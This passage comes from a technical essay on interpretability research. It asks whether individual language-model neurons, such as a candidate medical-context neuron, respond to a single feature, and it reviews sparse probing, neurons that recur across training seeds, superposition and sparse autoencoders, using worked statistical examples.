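The neuron has to be chosen using only the training data. A common mistake is to pick the best neuron on the whole dataset and cross-validate only the classifier, which lets the test documents influence the result. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a sound procedure for probes on learned features. The procedure repeats the selection within each of five training folds, removes test texts that also occur in the training data, and takes the final score from a separate test set. With the Pile, sequences from the same patent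 or long source file should also stay on the same side of the split.

In the 2023 results, Gurnee and colleagues fitted the probes on training text and scored them on held-out text, so choosing among thousands of neurons did not inflate the scores. But they then reported the highest held-out score across layers, which introduces a second selection bias. If all layers were equally good, the best of 6 would typically score about 1.3 standard errors too high and the best of 32 about 2.1, so the deepest models benefit slightly more. With thousands of test sequences the standard error is small, and I doubt that this changes any of their conclusions. Using a third portion of text only for the final score would remove the bias.

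Fresh documents from the same nine sources correct for luck, but they cannot reveal a response to other kinds of text.

### Good neurons and good classifiers

A probe's accuracy depends on which neurons it uses and how well it uses them. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that researchers had been confusing these two factors. Researchers usually ranked neurons with a probe, gave the top $k$ to the same probe, and treated its accuracy as a measure of the ranking.

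They separated the two by combining every ranking with every classifier. The rankings came from:

- the coefficients of a linear probe
- a Gaussian probe, which models each neuron's values as a bell curve for each label and adds neurons one at a time
- the difference of class means, which needs no classifier

They also reversed each ranking to put the worst neurons first, and added a random order. The classifiers were the linear and Gaussian probes. The tests covered grammatical attributes such as gender and tense, in nine languages and three layers of multilingual BERT, 156 combinations in total. The "neurons" here are the 768 entries of a word's vector, not MLP neurons.

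In almost half of the 156 cases, every proper ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the rest, either probe, Gaussian or linear, could do better with random or deliberately bad neurons than the other did with its own best neurons. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own.

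Part of the explanation is memorisation. Antverg and Belinkov assigned random labels to words and measured how well each probe learned them. The Gaussian probe learned them better, so some of its accuracy on real attributes probably came from remembering individual words. They call the gap between real and random-label accuracy "selectivity", which is a property of the probe and is unrelated to a neuron's selectivity.

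Gurnee and colleagues propose optimal search as a solution to this problem. If the solver proves that no other set of $k$ neurons gives a lower error, a poor ranking can't have caused a poor score. They add that a probe with very few neurons has little capacity to memorise.

This reply is mostly right for one neuron, because a researcher can try every neuron and a single threshold cannot memorise a vocabulary. The reply is weaker for larger $k$ because of the 50-neuron filter and the time limit. In either case, "optimal" means optimal for a particular type of classifier. Consider a neuron with an activation near 1 on medical text, near 0 on most other text and near 4 on Go code. No single threshold isolates the medical text, so the neuron would score poorly with a linear probe, while a Gaussian probe could recognise the middle range. Exhaustive searches with the two probes would therefore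 find different best neurons.

The 2021 paper's second criticism, which optimal search does not address, is that a model may not use the information a probe finds. To test this, Antverg and Belinkov shifted the values of the top-ranked neurons towards the average for a different label and checked whether the predicted word changed as intended. When they shifted 50 neurons chosen by mean difference for Spanish gender, 37% of predictions became the same word with a different gender. The mean-difference ranking was usually worse than the other two at classification but generally the best at finding neurons that affected the output. So the neuron that best predicts a label isn't necessarily the one that most affects the model's output.

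### One neuron or several

Average F1 in the 2023 results rises from about 0.83 with one neuron to about 0.90 with eight. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a large gain for a particular feature isn't necessarily evidence of superposition, because the feature may be composed of several others.

The team's clearest case of superposition is "social security" in Pythia-1B. Three neurons in one layer respond to the phrase but mostly not to "social" or "security" in other combinations. Each also responds to unrelated text, sometimes more strongly than to the phrase. But the unrelated text differs from neuron to neuron, so adding the three activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the team observed.

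The feature "athlete" is an example of composition. A model doesn't need a single neuron for it if it has one for each sport, because the union of those neurons covers the category. A feature can also be an intersection of other features. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer".

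All of these could occur with medicine:

| What the neurons respond to | Likely best single neuron | Activity on medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine plus something unrelated, different for each neuron (superposition) | High recall, low precision | Most are active together |
| Cardiology, oncology and psychiatry separately (union) | High precision, low recall | Usually one at a time |
| Biomedical subjects, and the style of abstracts (intersection) | High recall, low precision | Both are active together |

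A union is easy to recognise by checking which neurons are active at the same time. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this check cannot separate superposition from an intersection, and the table shows why. The two differ in what other text activates the neurons. In an intersection, one neuron would also fire on hospital scenes in novels and the other on abstracts about soil erosion, both of which make sense. In superposition, the other triggers would be unrelated to medicine.

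A gain from extra neurons may also reflect the dataset more than the model. For example, a second neuron that responds to percentages in brackets would improve the score for PubMed abstracts but have nothing to do with how the model represents medicine.

On average, larger Pythia models represented features with fewer neurons, most clearly for programming languages and facts about people. The number hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words. Some features took more neurons in larger models, which Gurnee and colleagues explain by neurons splitting. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. By the same logic, a good medicine neuron in Pythia-70M might correspond to several narrower neurons in Pythia-6.9B, each with lower recall.

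### Single-neuron probes since 2025

Later work has mostly used sparse probes to compare neurons with learned features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) introduced 113 yes-or-no tasks on subjects such as sentiment, code, language and factual knowledge. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used those tasks to compare MLP neurons with transcoder features in eight Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Transcoders are wider layers trained to imitate an MLP layer while keeping only a few features active at a time.

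Neurons in these newer models can take large negative or positive values, so the team treated each one as two units. The best single neuron had an average AUROC between 0.84 and 0.88, depending on the model. The best single transcoder feature averaged between 0.79 and 0.85, and scored lower than the neuron in every model. Using 16 neurons raised the averages to between 0.89 and 0.93, so one neuron was enough to get most of the achievable score.

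These figures are probably a little too high, because Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the layer that scored best on the test data for each task. With 300 test examples, half of them positive, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02, so picking the best of several similar layers could easily raise the score by a few hundredths. They chose layers this way for both neurons and transcoder features, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than the scores themselves.

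The same paper shows that a neuron can score well and still be the wrong one. The team repeated the 2023 compound-word experiment with 1,500 word pairs. For each pair, they searched the first six layers for the neuron that best separated the phrase from text with only one of its two words, this time choosing the layer on separate validation data. In Qwen 3 4B, the best neurons averaged an AUROC of about 0.95 in each layer. The team then searched a large web corpus for the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly. That text contained the word pair in only 0.6% of cases. In Gemma 3 4B it never did, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features.

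Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which splits its MLP layers into many specialised blocks, did better, at 20.1%. Those blocks contain about 90,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 per layer in Gemma 3 4B, so more neurons may be available to respond to one phrase.

The AUROC and the 0.6% are compatible because they were measured on different text. Every example in the probing data contained at least one of the two words, while the web corpus also contained other text that could activate the neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that their best neurons for the 113 tasks may also correlate with the label but respond most strongly to a different concept.

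Word pairs are rarer and narrower than domains, so a context neuron may well do better on this check. The check takes little extra work once a probe has identified the neuron.

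## Neurons that recur across training seeds

Top examples and sparse probes both depend on a person to supply the label, but researchers can test for recurrence without a label. They take several models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights, and check whether a neuron in one model has a counterpart in the others that is active on the same text. Gurnee and colleagues ran this test in 2024 and used the term "universal" for the neurons that passed.

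### Why recurrence might indicate a single feature

Each model starts from different random weights, so there is no reason to expect neuron 500 in one model to match neuron 500 in another. If neurons in five models still respond to the same text, the cause must be something the models share, such as their training data or architecture.

In the published version of their paper (June 2024), Gurnee and colleagues expect neurons that recur across seeds to be monosemantic. One of their two reasons is that important features tend to get their own neurons, at least in toy models of superposition. Models trained on the same data should mostly agree on which features are important, so their dedicated neurons should match.

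The other reason is that a polysemantic neuron is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in another model. Suppose a model has 10,000 features and each neuron responds to two of them, chosen at random from about 50 million possible pairs. A given neuron then has about a 0.2% chance of sharing its pair with at least one of the 98,304 neurons in a second GPT-2 medium model, and about a 1 in 70 billion chance of having a match in all of four other models. If each neuron responded to only one feature, every model would have about ten neurons for each feature, and matches would be easy to find.

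### Matching neurons across five models

The main experiment used five replications of GPT-2 medium, labeled a to e. Gurnee and colleagues ran them on 100 million tokens from the Pile's test set, in excerpts of 512 tokens. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the activations of each neuron in model a and those of every neuron in models b to e, about 39 billion correlations in all. Two of these models produce about 20 trillion activations on that much text, so the team kept running sums instead of storing every activation.

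The best match for neuron $i$ in model a is the neuron in another model that has the highest correlation with it. Almost any direction in a layer may track common properties of text to some extent, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that a neuron is special. The team therefore repeated the search after multiplying the activations of each layer in the other model by a random matrix. This approximate rotation replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer. If individual neurons had no special role, the mixtures would match neuron $i$ about as well as the real neurons do.

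The excess correlation is the average amount by which the real neurons do better:

$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(r_{i,m} - b_{i,m}\right)$$

The sum covers the four other models. For each model $m$, $r_{i,m}$ is the highest correlation between neuron $i$ in model a and any neuron in model $m$, and $b_{i,m}$ is the highest correlation between neuron $i$ and any of the random mixtures made from model $m$. As a hypothetical example, if a neuron's highest correlations with neurons in the four other models are 0.82, 0.78, 0.85 and 0.75, they average 0.80. If its highest correlations with the mixtures average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.60.

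The baseline is useful mainly because real structure in text can make different neurons correlate. Over 100 million independent tokens, two unrelated neurons would typically have a correlation of about 0.0001 by chance. Even allowing for the dependence between neighbouring tokens, chance could not produce a best match close to 0.5.

Subtracting the baseline may also lower the scores of genuine domain neurons. French text, for example, changes the activations of many neurons at once, so a random mixture of a layer's neurons may already track French fairly well. That would raise the baseline subtracted from a French neuron's score.

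### How many neurons recur

Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

| Model | MLP neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

The paper reports 1.23% for GPT-2 medium, but 1,253 of 98,304 neurons is 1.27%. The counts for the two smaller models are the published percentages multiplied by each model's number of neurons.

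A universal neuron in GPT-2 medium usually had a good match in all four other models. On average, its correlation with its best match was only 0.105 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. Matches also tended to occur at similar depths, which suggests that layers specialise in similar ways across seeds.

The high share of universal neurons in GPT-2 small is hard to explain. The paper suggests that such neurons may become rarer as models grow, but Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small and less than a third of its share, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

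The paper acknowledges that there is no principled threshold for universality, and the choice makes a large difference. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the matching on five GPT-2 small models with a smaller sample of text. At the latest checkpoint they studied, 11.33% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% passed 0.5, and 2.41% passed 0.6.

In the first version of their 2024 paper, Gurnee and colleagues took the low counts as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. They left that conclusion out of the published version, stating only that 1–5% of neurons pass a certain threshold. The later wording seems right to me, since a neuron can have a clear meaning without a counterpart in every model.

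Suppose a neuron in model a fires equally strongly on all medical text, which makes up 2% of the sample, and on nothing else. If model b has separate neurons for cardiology, cancer and psychiatry, each firing on a third of that text, the medicine neuron's highest correlation with any of them is 0.57. Subtracting a baseline of 0.20 leaves 0.37, so a perfectly selective medicine neuron would count as non-universal.

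### What universal neurons have in common

Gurnee and colleagues compared universal neurons with other neurons in the same layer and found several consistent differences:

- Universal neurons usually have large weights. Training with weight decay penalises large weights, so these neurons probably help reduce the model's prediction error enough to justify the cost.
- Their input bias is strongly negative, which keeps the pre-activation below zero on most tokens. As a result, they fire less often than other neurons.
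- Their pre-activations have high skew and kurtosis. High positive skew means that the distribution has a long tail on the right, and high kurtosis means that rare extreme values account for much of its spread.

The activations of most non-universal neurons have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, as in a normal distribution. Universal neurons usually have negative activations but occasionally have very positive ones, which is what one would expect from a monosemantic neuron, according to the paper.

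These statistics are good evidence that the neurons fire rarely and strongly, but not of what makes the neurons fire. A neuron with a pre-activation of 4 on 2% of tokens and −1 on the rest has a skew of about 6.9 and a kurtosis of about 48, whether that 2% is all medical text or half medical text and half Go code.

### Matching neurons to labels

To find out what the universal neurons respond to, the team inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as "contains a digit" or "is a plural noun". The team derived the labels from the model's vocabulary and from spaCy, a program that identifies parts of speech and other grammatical properties. For topics and contexts, the team used the Pile's source labels and a statistical topic model, whose topics they named by hand.

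The score for each neuron and label is the reduction in variance:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is the label, $\beta$ is the share of tokens with $y = 1$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The score measures how much less the activation varies once the tokens are split by label. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to a regression tree, which chooses each split by the same criterion.

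In a sample of ten tokens, two of them medical, a neuron might have activations of 5 and 3 on the medical tokens, 2 on one other token, and 0 on the remaining seven.

| Group | Share of tokens | Mean activation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.2 | 4 | 1 |
| Other | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| All tokens | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |

The weighted variance within the two groups is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.4375 = 0.55$, so the score is $1 - 0.55/2.8$, or about 0.80. The medical label accounts for about 80% of the variance in the neuron's activation. If the activation on the one non-medical token were 5 instead of 2, the score would fall to 0.43.

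For a yes-or-no label, this score is the square of the Pearson correlation between the label and the activation, so it is also sensitive to large activations. Squaring removes the sign, so a neuron that switches off on medical text can score as high as one that switches on.

The tests and manual inspection led the team to describe these main families:

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they occur |
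|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as whether it contains a comma | Most often layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | How far the token is from the start of the text | Mostly layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Spread through the model |
| Semantic | Topics, places or kinds of text | No depth given |

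Unigram neurons were the most common type. They include alphabet neurons, which respond most strongly to the token for a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with that letter. The team found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters.

Domain neurons belong to the semantic family. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, and they show another 30 neurons that are active on particular sources within the Pile, many of them on any non-English text. They say that semantic neurons are much harder to label automatically and that their tests probably missed many. We therefore can't use the published examples to estimate what share of universal neurons are domain neurons.

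Some universal neurons may not have a useful label for their input. Almost all universal neurons in later layers raise or lower the probability of a coherent set of next tokens, such as years. Others, called entropy neurons, change how confident the model's prediction is while barely changing which tokens it ranks highest, so they could recur in every seed and still have no domain. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, describes entropy neurons as having unusually large weights and acting through the model's final normalisation step.

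### The medical-context neuron

The medical neuron appears in the paper's opening figure, among other examples of universal neurons. The caption doesn't list the neuron's model, layer or number. According to an appendix, most plots in the main text come from a GPT-2 medium replication called arwen, so the neuron is probably one of that model's 98,304 neurons.

The figure shows the neuron's activations on medical text and on what the caption calls "non-medical distributions", presumably other sources in the Pile, since the team used source labels to find context neurons. The paper's text does not discuss the neuron again. It reports no precision, recall or firing threshold for it, and no search for other triggers in the wider corpus, like the search that exposed the "Schönhe" neuron in Pythia-70M.

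An accurate plot of activations by source can still hide many false positives, particularly if it scales each source's histogram to the same area. The first invented neuron fired on fewer than 2% of non-medical tokens. Those firings would be barely visible in such a plot, but they made up two in five of the neuron's total.

In the plot, the neuron responds to PubMed abstracts, even though all five GPT-2 models learned from OpenWebText and so probably saw few abstracts in training. It is therefore unlikely to be a detector for the page template of one health website. Its inclusion among the universal neurons also suggests that the other seeds contain a similar neuron, although the text does not give this neuron's excess correlation.

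The caption reasonably describes a promising candidate. Testing it would require identifying the neuron and counting its firings by source and activation band. The team's published code and data should make the neuron easier to find. Researchers could also compute the variance reduction for PubMed text across all neurons in arwen and measure the highest-scoring ones.

### From universal to monosemantic

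A high correlation between two neurons mostly reflects their large activations. Suppose medical text makes up 1% of a sample, and one neuron in each of two models has an activation of 5 on all of it. The table shows the correlation between these two neurons if they also respond to other text and have zero activation on the rest.

| Other text that activates the two neurons | Correlation | Precision of each neuron for medicine |
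|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100% |
| A different 5% of tokens for each neuron, with activation 1 | 0.83 | 17% |
| A different 5% of tokens for each neuron, with activation 2 | 0.53 | 17% |
| A different 0.05% of tokens for each neuron, with activation 5 | 0.95 | 95% |
| The same Go code for both neurons (1% of tokens), with activation 5 | 1.00 | 50% |

In the second row, five of every six firings are on non-medical text, and the two neurons never fire on the same non-medical text. Their correlation is still 0.83, and subtracting a baseline of 0.20 would leave it above the 0.5 threshold. All the top examples for both neurons would be medical. Recurrence and top examples can therefore support the same label simply because both depend mainly on the strongest activations.

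The fourth row concerns rare features. In a sample of 100 million tokens, each neuron would fire strongly 50,000 times on text that does not activate the other, but these firings would lower the correlation by only 0.05.

Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss near-duplicates, neurons within one model that seem to respond to the same thing. They were surprised to find so many among the universal neurons, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a sequence. They suggest that such neurons may respond to the same common features but be polysemantic, each with its own set of rarer features. Alternatively, the neurons may compute the same feature with independent errors, so that together they give a better estimate than any one of them.

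Very few of these neurons had nearly identical weights, which the paper counts as evidence for both explanations. But weights were more similar among universal neurons, so the effect may be small. The same reasoning applies to neurons matched between seeds, which could all respond to medicine but have unrelated rare triggers in each model.

The probability argument is supposed to rule out the case in the last row of the table, where both neurons respond to medicine and Go code. It assumes that unrelated features are about equally likely to share a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues state this assumption, but it may be wrong. Medicine and Go code hardly ever occur in the same passage, so sharing a neuron does the model little harm. The five models also learned from the same data, which could favour the same pairings in each. I think an exact match between arbitrary mixtures is still very unlikely,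 but the argument is weaker for features that are convenient to combine.

Shared false positives are more likely to come from related features. A neuron that responds to all biomedical writing, or to scientific prose in general, could easily recur across seeds because that kind of text is common and useful to recognise. Such a neuron might even be monosemantic. Its recurrence would then be good evidence that it has a stable meaning, but not that "medicine" is the right name for it.

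One way to tell these cases apart is to remove the medical text and recompute the correlation. It would fall to about −0.05 in the second and third rows and to about zero in the fourth, but stay at 1 in the last. If a real pair of neurons has a high correlation on the non-medical text, they share some other trigger, and reading that text should show whether it is biology or Go code.

Changing only the random seed is also a mild test, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. The models still share their architecture and training data, so any oddity in the data could produce the same neuron in all of them. A match between GPT-2 and Pythia would be stronger evidence, but the two families split text into different tokens, which makes their activations hard to compare token by token. Averaging activations over each document would avoid most of that problem for context neurons.

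### When universal neurons appear in training

Recurrence would be less informative if neurons kept gaining and losing their counterparts as training continued. Nandan and colleagues checked for this in five GPT-2 small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, or 25%, 50% and 75% of the full run. They used 5 million tokens from a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. They compared one reference model separately with each of the other four, which gave four sets of universal neurons.

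| Training steps | Universal at threshold 0.4 | At threshold 0.5 | At threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of universal neurons grew at every threshold, but most of the growth must have happened before the first checkpoint. At the 0.5 threshold, the share at 100,000 steps was already 83% of the share at 300,000. The experiment therefore shows that these neurons appear early, but not when or how they first form.

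Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at a later checkpoint. This is far more than expected by chance, since only about 5% of neurons were universal at any time. The share that stayed universal was above 90% in layers 10 and 11, the last two of the model's 12 layers, and lower in the early middle layers, roughly layers 2 to 5. Ablating universal neurons as a group also changed the model's predictions.

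Some of the neurons that lost their universal status may have changed very little, since a drop in excess correlation from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a loss. A neuron that stays above 0.5 may still have changed meaning, because the measurement compares it with other models at the same checkpoint, not with its own earlier activations. Correlating each neuron's activations at 200,000 steps with those at 300,000 steps would test this directly.

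The persistence results also combine all the families. Unigram neurons, which occur mostly in the first layers, probably change little once they respond to a particular word. Domain neurons could be less stable, particularly since the clearest context neurons in the 2023 Pythia search were mostly in middle layers. If medical abstracts make up 3% of the text, a sample of 5 million tokens contains only about 600 abstracts, so a study of persistence in medicine neurons would need more medical text.

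## Why selectivity falls below the strongest activations

Top examples and recurrence across seeds both depend mainly on a neuron's highest activations, so neither is good evidence about the weaker ones. For the invented neuron in the scoring example, 98% of tokens above an activation of 4 are medical, compared with 10% of those between 0 and 1. At least four things can cause such a drop. Some mean the label is wrong, but one can occur even in a neuron that distinguishes medicine from everything else and has no second feature.

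### Features that share neurons

In superposition, a neuron that responds most strongly to medicine may also respond, more weakly, to something unrelated, such as Go code. Gurnee and colleagues found a clear example in Pythia-1B, where three neurons all fire on "social security" as well as on unrelated text, and only the sum of their activations isolates the phrase.

The sum works because the three neurons have little in common apart from the phrase. In this made-up version, each neuron has one other trigger:

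| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Other trigger of A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Other trigger of B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Other trigger of C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A threshold of 5 on the sum isolates the phrase, but no threshold on neuron A alone does, because A activates more strongly on its other trigger.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that word sequences are well suited to sharing neurons because only one two-word sequence can end at any given token, so a layer can represent a huge number of them with little interference. They searched for neurons for 21 compound words, and all the neurons they found had higher recall than precision, as one would expect if each neuron also responded to other phrases.

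A researcher can test whether superposition lowers the selectivity of a suspected medicine neuron by adding its activations to those of other neurons in the same layer that fire on medical text. Superposition is the likely cause if precision rises sharply and the false positives are unrelated to medicine and differ from neuron to neuron.

The weights provide a weaker clue. In an idealised model of superposition, neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mostly in Pythia's early layers, and suggest that the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. But universal neurons in GPT-2 also tend to have large weights and strongly negative biases, and the 2024 paper on them predicts that they are monosemantic. A single neuron's weights therefore can't show whether it is involved in superposition.

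A neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. In one, the features are at right angles to each other but do not line up with neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where the training objective causes it. The imaginary model in this case has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each feature determines the next token.

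- If the neuron fires only on feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
- If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its average loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Training favours the polysemantic neuron because it gives the lower loss. The model never distinguishes A from B, so this is not superposition. If a neuron fired on medicine and Go code for this reason, also using the activations of other neurons might not separate the two.

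### Partial matches to the input weights

A neuron's pre-activation is a dot product plus a bias, so text that matches only some of its input weights can still produce a positive value. Suppose the residual stream has separate directions for a medical subject, research style and measured quantities, each with a strength of 1 when present and 0 when absent. A neuron might combine them like this:

$$\text{pre-activation} = 3 \times \text{medical} + 2 \times \text{research style} + 1 \times \text{quantities} - 2$$

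| Text | Medical | Research style | Quantities | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract of a drug trial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Hospital scene in a novel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Abstract on soil erosion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.16 |
| Travel guide | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.05 |

The neuron's top examples would all be drug trials and similar abstracts. A hospital scene and a soil science abstract would both produce an activation of 0.84, so the activation can't distinguish them. A bias of −3 would reduce the soil abstract's activation to zero, but it would do the same to the hospital scene's, so the neuron would gain precision and lose recall.

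Editing a text one property at a time can reveal partial matches. In the example, rewriting the drug trial as a fertiliser trial lowers the pre-activation from 4 to 1, while rewriting it in plain language but keeping the quantities lowers it to 2. False positives from partial matches also resemble the top examples in some respect, whereas Go code that activates a neuron through superposition need not resemble a drug trial.

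Bricken and colleagues raise the related possibility that a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder points in a slightly different direction from the feature they hoped to find, which would make its weaker activations inconsistent. The same geometry applies to a neuron. If its input weights have length 1 and lie 30 degrees from the direction for medicine, medical text of strength 5 contributes $5\cos 30° \approx 4.3$ to the dot product. An unrelated feature of strength 5, aligned with the perpendicular component of the weights, contributes $5\sin 30° = 2.5$. The highest activations would then come from medical text, but many of the middle ones would not.

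### A feature broader than the label

Medical text may be the strongest example of a broader category that the neuron responds to. A neuron for biomedical writing, for example, might activate most strongly on clinical abstracts and less strongly on botany papers and veterinary reports.

A researcher can test this by relabelling the same tokens with the broader label and plotting the share of tokens that fall under each label against activation. If the share of biomedical text stays high at activations where the share of medical text falls, the narrow label caused the decline. For the invented neuron, the broader label raises precision from 50% to 70% among tokens with activations above 1, so the narrow label explains some of the false positives, but not the 30% of tokens that fall outside both labels.

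A neuron is not polysemantic in the usual sense just because its label is too narrow or because it responds weakly to partial matches. A broader label fixes the first problem. For the second, a description such as "medical research, and more weakly anything that resembles it" may be as accurate as a short label can be.

### Rare text and common noise

Medical text makes up a small part of most corpora, so a small response to everything else can produce most of a neuron's firings. This can happen without any second feature. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 in medical text and on −1 in all other text. Dividing the two densities gives $e^{2x}$, so the odds that a token with pre-activation $x$ is medical are

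$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times e^{2x}$$

where $p$ is the base rate.

| Pre-activation | Share medical if 5% of text is medical | Share medical if 50% of text is medical |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 28% | 88% |
| 2 | 74% | 98% |
| 3 | 96% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.9% |

At a threshold of zero, this neuron fires on 84% of medical tokens and 16% of other tokens. In ordinary text, only 22% of the tokens it fires on are medical, although nearly all its top examples would be medical.

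Recomputing each band as if half the text were medical shows how much of the decline comes from the low base rate. For the invented neuron, this multiplies the odds that a token is medical by 19 in each band. The medical share becomes more than 99% above an activation of 4, 99% from 2 to 4, 94% from 1 to 2, and 68% from 0 to 1. Most of the decline above an activation of 1 therefore comes from the low base rate. Between 0 and 1, the neuron itself is also not very informative, since a medical token is only about twice as likely as a non-medical token to fall in that band.

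Rebalancing helps explain the decline but does not undo it, since in ordinary text 90% of the tokens in the lowest band are still non-medical. Reading these tokens is also necessary, because false positives from general noise should look like a random sample of non-medical text. If they cluster in Go code or biology papers, something more specific than noise is causing them.

### Sampling the whole range

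These causes can occur together in one neuron. To find them, a researcher can turn the band-by-band sampling described earlier into a blind test:

1. Run the model on a large random sample of text and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Divide the range from zero to the highest activation into bands.
3. Draw the same number of tokens at random from each band, from different documents if possible. Add some tokens on which the neuron does not fire.
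4. Shuffle the excerpts, hide their activations and sources, and have two people decide whether each one is medical.
5. Plot the medical share for each band with a margin of error.
6. Combine the bands, weighting each by its share of all firings or by its share of total activation.

Hiding the activations from the labeler matters because many excerpts are borderline. Someone who knows that a passage about nutrition came from the top band of a suspected medicine neuron will be more inclined to call it medical. A quick first plot can be made from the Pile's source labels, without reading any excerpts.

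Bands of equal width cover the whole range of strengths, but the top ones may contain very few tokens. Bands with equal numbers of tokens avoid that problem, but most of them cover only weak activations. For the invented neuron, eight of ten such bands would lie entirely below 1. The plot's precision also depends on sample size. If 44% of a band is medical, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 30 sampled excerpts and about 5 with 100.

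The choice of weights in step 6 depends on the claim. Weighting by the number of firings gives precision. Weighting by activation gives the share of the neuron's total positive activation that falls on medical text:

$$\text{activation-weighted share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{medical}} \max(a_i, 0)}{\sum_{i} \max(a_i, 0)}$$

| Activation | Share of firings | Share of total activation | Share medical |
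|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 98% |
| 2 to 4 | 2.7% | 11.2% | 79% |
| 1 to 2 | 13.9% | 29.3% | 44% |
| 0 to 1 | 83.3% | 58.6% | 10% |

The invented neuron has a precision of 17% and an activation-weighted share of about 28%. Weighting by activation raises the figure because the stronger bands are more medical, but the lowest band still supplies more than half of the total activation.

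### Neurons and learned features in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues used a version of this method in 2023 because, they say, many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when researchers read only their top examples. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on the Pile, then trained sparse autoencoders on the neurons' activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates the 512 activations as a sum of learned features, each a direction across many neurons. A penalty keeps most features at zero on any one token. The main autoencoder had 4,096 features.

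The team divided the activation range of each neuron or feature into 11 equal intervals between zero and its maximum. A blinded annotator, who was also one of the paper's authors, scored samples from 412 intervals across 162 neurons and features. The score reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the effect on the predicted tokens.

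The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Anthropic's model Claude, using explanations it had written, also predicted feature activations better than neuron activations. Even for the learned features, stronger activation intervals fitted the explanation better than weaker ones.

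Selectivity can fall sharply at weaker activations even when a feature's label is accurate. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic accounts for 81% of all tokens on which the feature is active, 98% of those with activations above 5, and 25% of those on which the feature is barely active.

The share is only 25% largely because few tokens are Arabic. Even the Arabic feature's weakest activations raise the odds that a token is Arabic about 250-fold, whereas activations in the invented neuron's lowest band only double the odds of medical text. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the Arabic feature's activations by size, they found that most of the total came from Arabic text.

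The neuron that correlated best with this feature responded instead to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. The team suggests that languages are good candidates for superposition because they rarely occur together. The neuron's mixed response is some evidence against assuming that every language gets its own neuron, although a layer with only 512 neurons has little room for dedicated ones.

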